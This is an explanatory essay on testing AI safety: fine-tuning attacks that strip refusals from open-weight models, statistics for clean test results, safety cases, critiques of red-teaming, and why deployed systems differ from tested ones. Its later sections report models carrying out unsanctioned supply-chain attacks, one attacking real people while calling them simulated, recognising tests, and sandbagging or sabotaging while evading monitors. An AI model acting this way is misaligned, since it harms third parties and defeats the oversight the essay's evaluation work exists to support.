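Very few developers of popular open-weight models reported fine-tuning attacks in 2025. Casper and colleagues examined the documents for the most popular model from each of the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads that had released general-purpose models that year. Of these ten models, which included Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3, only OpenAI's had documents that mentioned attacks on the weights. The documents for several image and video generators didn't mention them either. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may have run tests without reporting them.

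Their sample ends in October 2025, so it doesn't cover Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4 or the other large open models of 2026. The finding that gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model with such tests therefore applies only up to that date.

The available evidence from 2026 doesn't suggest that fine-tuning attacks before release have become routine. The model card for Muse Glimmer reports none. Meta rated the model's cyber risk as moderate or lower because it is generally weaker than Muse Spark, a closed Meta model with the same rating. When Meta released an earlier open model, Code World Model, it said it had left out malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that a malicious user wouldn't be an expert in developing language models. That assumption is hard to defend for a model anyone can download, since one expert can share an altered copy with everyone else.

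Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, released GLM-5.3 in stages. It first let selected security partners test the model under controlled conditions, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This account comes from Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. They don't say whether anyone ran fine-tuning attacks on the weights, but a staged release leaves time for such attacks while the developer can still decide not to publish.

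Outside researchers have done some of the testing that developers left out, usually after release. *Illusory Safety* (2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that a variant of jailbreak-tuning removed DeepSeek-R1's refusals while preserving the quality of its answers. The article also reports that refusals were easy to remove from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, all closed models that customers could fine-tune at the time.

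Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports that, in an independent evaluation of Kimi K2.5, an expert cut the model's refusals on standard tests from 100% to 5% with less than $500 of computing and about ten hours of work. The evaluators believed that the altered model had kept nearly all its abilities. Such results are useful to businesses choosing a model and to the developer of the next one, but nobody can recall the released weights.

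Evaluators have little need to fine-tune away a model's refusals if it rarely refuses. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 helped the British and American agencies with exploits and offensive operations without any resistance. They would have learned little more about its cybersecurity abilities by removing its refusals. Training the model to get better at these tasks, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, would have been more useful.

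### Test versions that don't refuse

A refusal can make a capable model look incapable. Suppose a model refuses a share $r$ of the questions on a test and correctly answers a share $q$ of the rest. Its score is

$$(1-r)q.$$

If a model refuses 90% of a test's questions and gets 60% of the others right, it scores 6%. Without refusals, it would score about 60% without having learned anything new, assuming the refused questions are no harder. METR therefore asked OpenAI to report which of gpt-oss's failures were refusals and which came from a lack of ability.

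Developers can keep refusals from affecting test results by testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse, often called a "helpful-only" model. They can make one by training the refusals away or by leaving out most of the safety training. OpenAI used a helpful-only o3 in its biology comparison to estimate what somebody could get from the closed model by using jailbreaks or splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. It used the ordinary o3 on the cybersecurity tests, where the model refused only 0.7% of the time, so a helpful-only version would have made almost no difference.

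This is a good way to use weight attacks on a closed model, because it doesn't depend on whether fine-tuning predicts which prompts will work. The developer assumes that somebody will eventually get past the refusals and asks how much harm the model could then do. The quality of the refusals matters much less if the model could do very little harm, and if it could do a great deal, the developer knows how much depends on its filters and account checks.

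Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI have published a toolkit for comparing safety-trained models with helpful-only ones. They call the difference in dangerous ability between the two the "safety gap". Tse and colleagues cite evidence that this gap grows as models get larger, which we'd expect if larger models know more while their refusals stay about as easy to remove. Tests of the released version therefore become more misleading as models improve.

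### Legal duties and voluntary frameworks

No widely applicable law specifically requires a fine-tuning attack before release. The European Union's AI Act comes closest. Article 55 requires companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" to carry out adversarial testing, with no exception for open-weight models, but it doesn't mention fine-tuning. Those companies can choose to follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guidance on misuse risk is also voluntary.

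A regulator could reasonably argue that adversarial testing of an open model must include fine-tuning, because real attackers will use it. A developer could reply that the law lets the company choose its methods. Until a regulator or court decides, the duty to do adversarial testing is clearer than any duty to include fine-tuning in it.

Companies' own policies can be more demanding. OpenAI has said for some time that tests of an open model should cover the ways a malicious group could feasibly modify it, including fine-tuning. Its study of gpt-oss followed from that position. But OpenAI can revise its policy, and other developers do not have to adopt it.

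The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI, published in November 2026, is the most explicit. Tse and colleagues write that developers should treat tests of a model's worst-case abilities under adversarial fine-tuning as "a necessary step" for open release. They also want auditors to have full access to the weights, and list pruning, merging and distillation among the changes a thorough test should cover. Developers should repeat the relevant tests after a material change to the model.

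The results then help put a model in one of three zones. A green model is acceptable even after someone has removed its refusals or maliciously fine-tuned it, and the developer can publish its weights. The developer should restrict access to a yellow model or release it in stages. A red model should stay unreleased until the developer has evaluated it again.

Tse and colleagues also argue that open models should have lower danger thresholds than closed ones. Under that rule, OpenAI couldn't rely on gpt-oss being no more capable than o3. It would have to show that a model at o3's level was safe without monitoring.

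It's encouraging that Z.AI, a leading developer of open models, helped write the framework, but it is only a recommendation. It also leaves a lot to judgement, with no minimum budget for the attack and no score that would make a model yellow or red. It allows a simplified evaluation for models well below the frontier, so a developer could describe its model that way and do much less. Z.AI also has an interest in rules that its own releases can meet. The framework would be easier to enforce if an outside body decided which models count as near the frontier.

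### Cost, access and security

Cost is a weak reason to skip the simplest attack, which removes a model's refusals. If $500 and ten hours of expert work are enough to do this to Kimi K2.5, its developer could have found out for a tiny fraction of the cost of building the model. Trying to maximise a dangerous skill is much more expensive. OpenAI allowed for an attacker with a seven-figure budget, and it needed specialist data and biologists to set the expert scores. A small company releasing a modest model can't do all that, and probably doesn't need to if stronger open models are already available. The expensive attack makes most sense for a model that would be among the best available.

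Outside testers' lack of access is a more serious difficulty. Before release, only the developer has the weights, and it may not want to share them. The auditor then has to trust the developer's attack, as METR largely did with gpt-oss. Access can also be limited in other kinds of investigation. A commenter discussing METR's 2026 report on the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, quotes METR as saying that its original plan allowed two days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI invited METR back twice because the data it first provided were too limited.

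Auditors could attack the model without taking a copy of the weights. They could work on the developer's own machines, or use a private fine-tuning service that runs their training jobs without revealing the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer could offer such a service as a stage before open release. The service would normally leave the training data unrestricted, since the purpose is to see what people would do with the open model. If it allowed only fine-tuning, auditors couldn't test pruning or direct edits to the weights, which anyone who downloaded the model could try.

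Auditors also need legal protection. Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers don't consistently promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers, and that some have terms or technical barriers that obstruct safety tests. Developers can easily remove these obstacles.

The attack creates a more dangerous model than the original, and somebody could steal or leak it. OpenAI kept its attacked versions private and described its training only in general terms. It also relied mostly on harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks, such as finding errors in ordinary laboratory protocols.

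The added danger from the attacked copy depends on what the developer did to it. If the developer only removed the refusals from a model that it then releases, theft of the copy hardly matters, because anyone can make another cheaply. A copy that has learned a dangerous skill from expert data and a company's best training methods is much more valuable to a thief. The developer should keep such a copy on isolated machines, let very few people use it, and delete it once nobody needs to check the results.

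A thief who could steal the helpful-only version of a closed model could probably also steal the ordinary version and remove its refusals, so the helpful-only version adds only modest danger as long as the developer protects both equally well. The safety case for the test should therefore cover weight security. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* covers both weight security and tests of dangerous abilities. The hardest case is a model that fails the test before a planned open release. If the attacked copy of gpt-oss had reached High, OpenAI would have had to protect both that copy and the original, because a thief with the original could have tried to repeat the attack.

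## What can be claimed when a suite finds few or no failures?

Even a thousand failed attacks prove only that those attacks failed with the effort the testers allowed. They don't rule out a weakness, which a single successful attack would prove once someone had checked that the answer was harmful.

According to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*, the UK AI Security Institute drew on two years of testing and reported that every system it had tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass. So when a suite finds no failures, the testers most likely stopped too early or left out the attack that would have worked.

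### The arithmetic of zero failures

Testers can still put a number on a clean result. If a model fails on a share $p$ of requests and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

With no failures in 3,000 tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. A rate of 0.1% would still mean about 1,000 failures in a million similar requests. Testers would need about three million tests without a failure to lower the limit to one in a million.

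A few failures don't raise the upper limit on the failure rate much. One failure in 3,000 tests gives a limit of about 0.16%, and three give about 0.26%, so a developer gains little by explaining away a single bad answer.

If the judge recognises only a share $t$ of the real failures, the limit becomes $3/(nt)$, so a judge that misses half of them doubles the limit to 0.2%. The tests may also be less independent than they look. A suite might reach 3,000 tests by wording each of 300 requests in ten ways. If the model responds to all ten versions alike, the suite effectively has 300 tests, and the limit is about 1%.

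### Why the limit doesn't cover attackers

The calculation assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests. That's a fair assumption for ordinary users but not for attackers, who look for requests that work.

Suppose one prompt in 100,000 gets past a model's refusals. Testers who try 3,000 random prompts have a 97% chance of finding none that work. An attacker whose program tries a million random prompts will almost certainly find one and can post it online. Everyone who copies it will succeed, so the failure rate in real use depends on how many people copy the prompt and hardly at all on how rare it was. Real attackers do better than random search, as Nasr and colleagues showed with their adaptive attacks.

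It would make more sense to count attackers than requests. If 20 skilled teams each spend a month on a model and all of them fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate of similar teams is

$$1-0.05^{1/20}\approx 14\%.$$

Even a 5% chance of success for each expert team would be worrying, because among 100 teams there would be a 99% chance that at least one succeeded, and one is enough if it shares the method. Testing with twenty expert teams would be expensive by current standards, and the result would still be weak evidence.

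### Forecasting rare failures

A yes-or-no result doesn't show how often a prompt works, and a prompt that never works is safer than one that works once in a thousand tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these rates to predict failures that a small test would miss. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, and they tested Anthropic's models.

They first estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Then they look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of prompts increases. If $Q(n)$ is the probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds, they expect that, for large $n$,

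$$-\ln Q(n)\approx C\,n^{-\beta}.$$

The constants $C$ and $\beta$ come from the ten riskiest prompts in the test. The form of the equation comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use, for example, to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

In an example with invented numbers, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 0.2%. If $Q$ is this probability threshold, $-\ln Q$ falls from 9.21 to 6.21, so a tenfold increase in prompts multiplies it by about 0.67. If that ratio holds, two more tenfold increases bring it to 2.83, which corresponds to a probability of about 6%. A test of 1,000 prompts would therefore predict that the worst of 100,000 prompts works about 6% of the time, even though the worst prompt in the test nearly always failed.

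To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model without refusals write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of the prompts to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The more dangerous mistake is to forecast too low, which happened 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts was too low 72% of the time.

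The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been enormous. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but is often tiny. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the team sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key word. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would work on more than half of its tries.

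Jones and colleagues also found that harm can build up without any especially bad prompt, because small chances add up over many prompts.

The method seems well worth using, but like the zero-failure calculation, it assumes that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same source and that attackers don't adapt. Jones and colleagues' longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the test, while popular models answer billions of queries a day. They point out that testers can instead search for rare behaviour directly, by optimising prompts or fine-tuning the model. Such a search may find behaviour too rare ever to occur in real use, or miss behaviour by looking in the wrong place. Forecasts and attacks fail for different reasons, so a developer should want both.

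### What testers can claim

A supportable claim names the checkpoint (the exact saved copy of the weights), the attacks, the budget, the metric and the date. For prompt attacks, with invented details, it might read:

> From 1 to 14 March, testers ran four named attacks, one of them adaptive, on checkpoint 2.1 with its filters on. Each attack had up to 500 attempts at each of 300 requests about biological weapons. The judge, which caught 90% of the harmful answers in a sample checked by experts, found no harmful answers.

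This covers up to 600,000 attempts at 300 requests. The attempts at one request are not independent of each other, so it is sounder to divide three by the number of requests, which gives a limit of about 1%, or slightly more after allowing for the judge's misses. Dividing three by the number of attempts would give a misleading limit of 0.0005%. The 1% limit applies only to similar requests under the same four attacks.

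The claim doesn't cover other attacks, more patient attackers, someone who splits a harmful project into harmless-looking questions, or later versions of the filters. It also gives no direct evidence about the model without its filters, which is what someone who stole the model would have.

A claim about weight attacks needs different details:

> In March, testers fine-tuned checkpoint 2.1 on up to 5,000 harmful examples, using LoRA, full fine-tuning and jailbreak-tuning. They ran 40 trials of each attack, with five repeats per trial, for a total of $4,000. Among copies that kept at least 90% of their general ability, the highest harm score was 0.35, compared with 0.30 before the attacks.

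This claim doesn't cover pruning, direct edits to the weights, reinforcement learning, or attackers who have better data, have more money, or would accept losing more than a tenth of the model's general ability. It doesn't cover prompts either, because fine-tuning usually, but not always, obtained at least as much as prompts did in the experiments by Che and colleagues.

Almost no current model could support the second claim as written, because fine-tuning attacks succeed against nearly all of them. An accurate claim will usually state how much effort a successful attack takes instead. Results for prompt attacks may also need to be reported this way. The UK institute still found a way past every system, but its testers, who had once needed only minutes to find a universal jailbreak, took longer to find one, an improvement that a yes-or-no result would not have shown.

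The claim includes a date because a result can become outdated even if the weights stay the same. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists developments that can change what a model can do for its users, including a new fine-tuning service, new software for running models as agents, and newly discovered ways around safeguards. The developer of a hosted model can respond by updating it. The developer of an open-weight model can't update copies that people have already downloaded, so those copies remain after the claim no longer holds.

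### From a result to a safety case

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much harm to expect, which an attack success rate doesn't measure. A safety case is supposed to connect that rate to the expected harm. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes, but the debate about applying them to advanced AI is young.

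*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't do enough harm to matter. In a control case, the developer accepts that it could, but argues that safeguards will stop people from using it that way. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for an inability case in cybersecurity. OpenAI's argument for releasing gpt-oss was close to an inability case, and it needed evidence from fine-tuning attacks because anyone could remove the model's refusals.

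*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed published example of the second kind. It describes a hypothetical hosted assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and a paid red team tries to get them answered. The developer records how long each tester takes and adds time for the accounts it would have banned.

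The developer then estimates the yearly harm:

$$R=aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt.$$

Here $a$ is the number of attempts per year, $D$ is the average damage from a successful one, $f(t)$ describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and $p(t)$ is the chance of success after time $t$. Safeguards work by making attackers slower. If getting past them takes extra time $E$, then

$$p_{\text{guarded}}(t+E)=p_{\text{unguarded}}(t).$$

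In the full model, $E$ can grow with the number of requests. To find the harm the assistant adds, the developer subtracts the harm that would have happened without it.

The expected number of successes can depend heavily on estimates that don't come from the red team. As a simplified example, suppose 20 novices a year make an attempt, and each one who works for 30 days with an unguarded model has a 10% chance of success. If 40% would work that long, we should expect $20\times0.4\times0.1=0.8$ successes a year. The red team finds that evading the safeguards adds 60 days. Experts think only 5% of novices would persist for 90 days, which cuts the expected number to 0.1. But if the true share is 20%, the expected number is 0.4, four times as high, with the same red-team results.

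The red team measures only $E$. Experts estimate the number of attackers, their patience and the damage they would do. The developer also needs experts to confirm that the test requests resemble what a real attacker would ask, that no other route to serious harm matters, and that illegal tactics, which the red team can't use, wouldn't make evasion much easier. It must also assume that the model behaves in use as it did in the tests. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They still think it is better than no model, which seems right as long as nobody treats the output as a measurement.

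In their example, the developer keeps testing after release and promises to fix a dangerous weakness, or restrict access, within a month. In their simulation, the risk takes three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appears, so a month is soon enough. That result depends on their example settings and on the harm taking a novice weeks or months to cause. They leave open the problem of harms that need only a few requests or a few days.

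The case also depends on the safeguards staying in place. Clymer and colleagues support this partly by saying that no outsider seems both motivated and able to remove them. That may be reasonable for a well-guarded hosted model, but it is false once the weights are released or stolen. The developer of an open model therefore has to rely mainly on an inability case or argue that society can withstand the misuse.

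The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* is less ambitious. It recommends that developers state what the safeguards must prevent and against whom, describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular retests, and then decide whether all this is enough. It also recommends that third parties collect or assess the evidence. The guidance does not cover model theft, so a developer could follow every step and still have no defence against a thief who modifies the weights. Its successor, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, presents the safety case by Clymer and colleagues as one way to set thresholds for the final decision, and recommends that developers keep revising such a case as threats change.

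### Training to the suite

Developers benefit from good scores on public suites, and can get them by making a model safer or by fitting it to the test, which can happen without any dishonesty. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, each of which fails on 3% of harmful requests, and tests them all on the same 300 requests. The average version will fail nine times, but the best will typically fail only about four times, by luck. The developer releases that version and reports a failure rate of 1.3%, but it will fail on about 3% of new requests. Training directly on the suite's attacks widens the gap between the reported and actual failure rates, as it did for the HarmBench model that learned to withstand GCG.

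Testers can protect a suite by holding back some of its attacks. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a developer shouldn't train on the red team's queries, except through the routine patching that real attackers would also face. They don't test whether this helps, and the best evidence comes from experiments with other aims. In the work by Che and colleagues, the UK institute's private attack outperformed fine-tuning more often than the public prompt attacks did. Skye and Eam's model exceeded its limit on refusals only on held-back questions. Both cases suggest that hidden tests reveal problems that familiar ones miss, but neither measures how much a developer had overfitted to a suite.

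A held-back test also becomes less useful over time, because a developer learns a little about its contents each time it sees its score and changes the model in response. Replacing old requests and attacks with new ones should slow this, but there seems to be no good measurement of how often a suite needs it. Replacing them also makes scores harder to compare from year to year, and secrecy prevents other researchers from checking whether the hidden requests were sensible. Someone outside the developer has to be trusted to hold the secret part.

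Outside testers have less reason to want a model to pass, and they may catch claims that overstate its danger as well as claims that understate it. The government testers who attacked Anthropic's filters found weaknesses that the company then fixed. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* claims more broadly that the institute's work strengthens safeguards in real systems. The longer times to find a universal jailbreak fit this claim, but companies were also improving their safeguards for other reasons, and the government is assessing its own agency.

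Red-teamers' financial incentives also matter. Clymer and colleagues would pay them large sums for getting past the safeguards and would make sure they own no shares in the developer. An outside firm that hopes to be hired again has a similar but milder conflict of interest.

### Is red-teaming security theatre?

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argue in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that offering red-teaming as the answer to every risk comes close to security theatre, a measure that reassures people without making them much safer. They examined six exercises, on Bing Chat, GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Claude, and several models at the hacker conference DEF CON. All six found problems, but none led to a decision not to release a model.

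That record doesn't prove the tests were meaningless, since the developers may have been able to fix what the testers found. But Feffer and colleagues often couldn't tell whether the developers had fixed the problems. Only three of the six exercises published examples of the harmful behaviour, and no rules required anyone to report the fixes. Red-teaming could then become "approval-stamping", in which a company says it held a test but gives no details. Conflicting interests may keep an internal team from ever recommending that a release be stopped, while an external team might recommend it but lack the power to insist.

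The set-up also affected what the testers looked for. Crowdworkers and conference visitors had about 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to look for harms that were easy to produce, so harder ones may have gone untested. A low failure count from such an exercise would provide almost no evidence about what a determined attacker could do.

Feffer and colleagues still support red-teaming. In all six cases it exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They want it used alongside audits and other evaluations, with a clear scope and a public account of what happened afterwards. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) takes a similar view and criticises current efforts for focusing too narrowly on technical flaws in models.

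Practitioners accept some of this. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on Microsoft's own work, acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether current efforts are effective. It recommends imitating real attacks on whole products instead of relying on safety benchmarks for the model alone. In the talk *Safeguards in 2025+*, Xander Davies of the UK institute says he thinks it will probably be too hard to prevent jailbreaks forever, and that developers should aim to notice each one and fix it quickly. On that view, red-teaming is useful mainly for finding the next flaw to fix, so a run that finds none is less useful.

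A more recent case offers some support to both sides. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the existing pre-release tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access to it. The company then built new tests from those failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access. None of the six earlier exercises had led a developer to stop using a model because of what it found. OpenAI did so, but it found the problem by using the model rather than by running its suite.

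The charge that red-teaming is theatre is hardest to answer when no result could have changed the release decision. Feffer and colleagues' questions for future exercises include what level of risk is acceptable, which should be settled before testing starts. If a developer published its answer and the result that would delay a release, outsiders could check whether testing could have changed the decision. OpenAI kept its thresholds for gpt-oss private.

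## Why might a deployed system behave differently from the model that was tested?

Testers examine one copy of a model under conditions they control. The public uses a product built around that model, or a copy that someone has altered, often for tasks the testers never tried. These differences can make a test result either too alarming or too reassuring.

### Filters, monitoring and tools

In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers turned off. These filters block dangerous hacking activity and are one of the model's main safeguards. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) tested whether the model would try to plant malicious code in software that its target uses, which is called a supply-chain attack. The team gave the model hard hacking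 challenges and told it which networks it could attack. The model also appeared to have internet access. Nobody had asked it for a supply-chain attack, and the software's developers had nothing to do with the challenge.

GPT-6 Astra carried out a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and zero for GPT-5.5. No real developer was at risk, because another language model simulated all network and internet responses.

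The 29.2% almost certainly overstates what would happen with the released product, since Souly and colleagues think OpenAI's safeguards would have blocked much of this activity. Suppose the classifiers stop 95% of such attacks, an invented figure. Then the share of runs with a successful attack would be

$$0.292\times 0.05\approx 1.5\%.$$

A filter's success rate depends on the attack. It may catch an obviously malicious program but miss a series of steps that each look harmless.

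Testing without the filters is still useful, because they can fail, and anyone who stole the weights could run the model without them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says its safeguards have to cover both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. Testing the model without filters shows how much protection against its own unauthorised actions depends on them.

OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) without the production safeguards, so they measure only one layer of protection. For customers, OpenAI adds classifiers and monitors everything the model does with tools. But when OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got away with sabotage.

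Tools can make a deployed system more dangerous than the tested model. A browser accounted for much of gpt-oss's improvement in biology, so a test without one would have underestimated what an attacker could do. Time limits have a similar effect; AISI reports that raising the usual limits on computing time changes how capable AI agents appear.

A single test can both overstate and understate what a deployed system can do. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over in every completed run. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had no security staff to respond and lacked some standard Windows protections, and a set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. All of this made the task easier than a real attack. But AISI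 said that a larger budget, better software for running the model, or a person guiding it could have improved the results. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, so many attackers could afford to spend more.

OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards, according to the Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, from TRT Haber. This is a good reason not to use the result to predict what ordinary customers could do, but it matters much less to someone worried about stolen weights.

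### The attacked copy is a different model

Unlike turning off filters, a fine-tuning attack changes the model itself. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples made GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with most harmful requests, but ordinary users still had the original model, which rarely complied with them.

Using the attacked copy to predict how the original ordinarily behaves will overstate the risk, sometimes enormously. The attack may have added some of the bad behaviour, as in the emergent misalignment experiments. With an open-weight model, the attacked copy is much closer to something people will use, and the test may understate the risk if other attackers have better data or more patience.

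Tse and colleagues would therefore assess a closed model by what the whole system can do with its instructions, refusals and monitoring in place, and an open one by the most that a well-resourced attacker could get from the weights by fine-tuning. A company that sells access to a model and publishes its weights would need both assessments. The closed-model assessment is also incomplete if somebody might steal the weights.

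AISI's test of Astra falls between these two. The researchers removed the outer filters but left the weights unchanged, so the result is evidence about what Astra tends to do in those situations. Fine-tuning Astra to attack would probably have given a higher figure, but that figure would have been weaker evidence of Astra's own tendencies.

### When a model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. If it treats the test environment as simulated, it may do things it would avoid on a live network, and the test will overstate the risk. The test will understate the risk if the model instead behaves unusually well because it picks up signs that its conduct is being checked.

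In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) looked for both problems in eight models, using the same kind of simulated hacking challenge. They read the models' chains of thought, the working text a model writes before it acts. Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and the Opus models come from Anthropic, and the others from OpenAI. The results for Astra and Sol differ slightly from the September figures.

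| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Runs in which it wrote that its tools were returning fabricated results | Main reason it gave for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% | Out of scope or harmful |
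| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |

The zero for GPT-5.5 is less reassuring than the one for Opus 5.5. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it predicted that the attack would fail, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might carry it out.

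Astra's result is hard to interpret because it may have attacked partly because it thought the targets were fake. But in the September test it often called the same target real at one point and simulated at another, and it sometimes attacked a target it had called probably real. Some of its evidence was also wrong. It treated one 64-character string as a sign of fakery because it thought the string had 63 characters. Attacking a fake target also still broke the rules of the challenge.

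Mythos 5 attacked more often than any other model but rarely wrote that its tools were returning fabricated results. In an incident in July 2026, it attacked real people while writing that they were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend taking misconduct seriously even when a model says that it is in a simulation. That seems right, since a model can also mistake a real situation for a simulation in ordinary use.

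The newer Anthropic models have the opposite problem. Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs that someone might be testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). Its successors mentioned this much more often and almost never attacked. The researchers can't confidently say whether the successors are better behaved or just better at recognizing this kind of test.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let $a$ be the share of runs in which a model suspects a test, $r_1$ its rate of misconduct in those runs, and $r_0$ its rate in the others. The testers observe

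$$r=a\,r_1+(1-a)\,r_0.$$

Suppose testers see misconduct in 1% of runs, and the model suspects a test in 80% of runs and always behaves well in those. The misconduct rate in the remaining runs is then $r_0=0.01/0.2=5\%$, five times the reported 1%. This calculation assumes that the model writes down its suspicions and that the runs in which it suspects nothing resemble real use, neither of which is certain.

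Testers could check whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior by suppressing that recognition. They could find a direction in the model's activations that separates prompts that look like tests from those that look like ordinary use, then subtract it while the model runs, as an attacker can do with the refusal direction. If misconduct rises, recognition may have been reducing it. But the edit could also have damaged the model's caution, so the testers should compare it with removing a random direction. If misconduct doesn't change, the model may still recognize tests and have only stopped writing about them. Training a model to treat tests as ordinary work has similar problems, and both methods leave the testers studying an altered model.

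Another approach is to change the evidence without changing the model. Järviniemi and colleagues did this with the July incident. In long tasks, the software periodically replaces a model's history with a summary to keep the model from running out of room. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and added facts suggesting that the project's maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation, and separately asked it about the situation.

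With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even with 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in only 3 of 25 runs. A model's conduct may therefore depend less on whether it thinks a situation is real than its written reasoning suggests.

Tests that are harder to recognise would help, but they are difficult to make. In April 2026, AISI described an agent that worked out the institute's name from inside a closed-off test environment, despite efforts to prevent this. It also inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of the institute's research history.

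Fine-tuning attacks avoid some of these problems. If a model refuses more often when a prompt looks like a test, prompt attacks will make it look safer than it is, but fine-tuning can remove its refusals whatever caused them. Training on correct answers can also recover knowledge that a model withholds, though reinforcement learning does so less reliably. However, the attacked copy could still recognise a test when the testers question it afterwards. Fine-tuning attacks also cannot show how the original model behaves in situations that look unmonitored to it.

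### Long tasks

Most suites send a model a request and score its answer. An AI agent may work for hours, run into obstacles and choose its own way around them, so it has many more chances to do something it shouldn't. If each step carried an independent 0.1% chance of an unauthorised action, a 200-step task would have an 18% chance of including at least one.

The July incident happened during one of these long tasks. AISI was comparing two simulated networks by running seven models on them, with 122 runs in total. It had turned off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents real internet access. Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took two unauthorised actions. The instructions listed the networks the agents could attack but didn't cover how they could use the internet, and AISI considers this omission a possible cause.

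The software developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents in this set-up attacked real targets. He has a point, but the set-up can't explain why rates ranged from zero to 60% across models in the later simulations, where all of them ran without classifiers.

A suite of direct questions would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model could usually say the attack was wrong once it had enough information. Five of the six other models in the replay experiment also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. For some of them, though, this gap between answers and actions depended on how the question was worded. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they had little information about how the companies trained the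 models.

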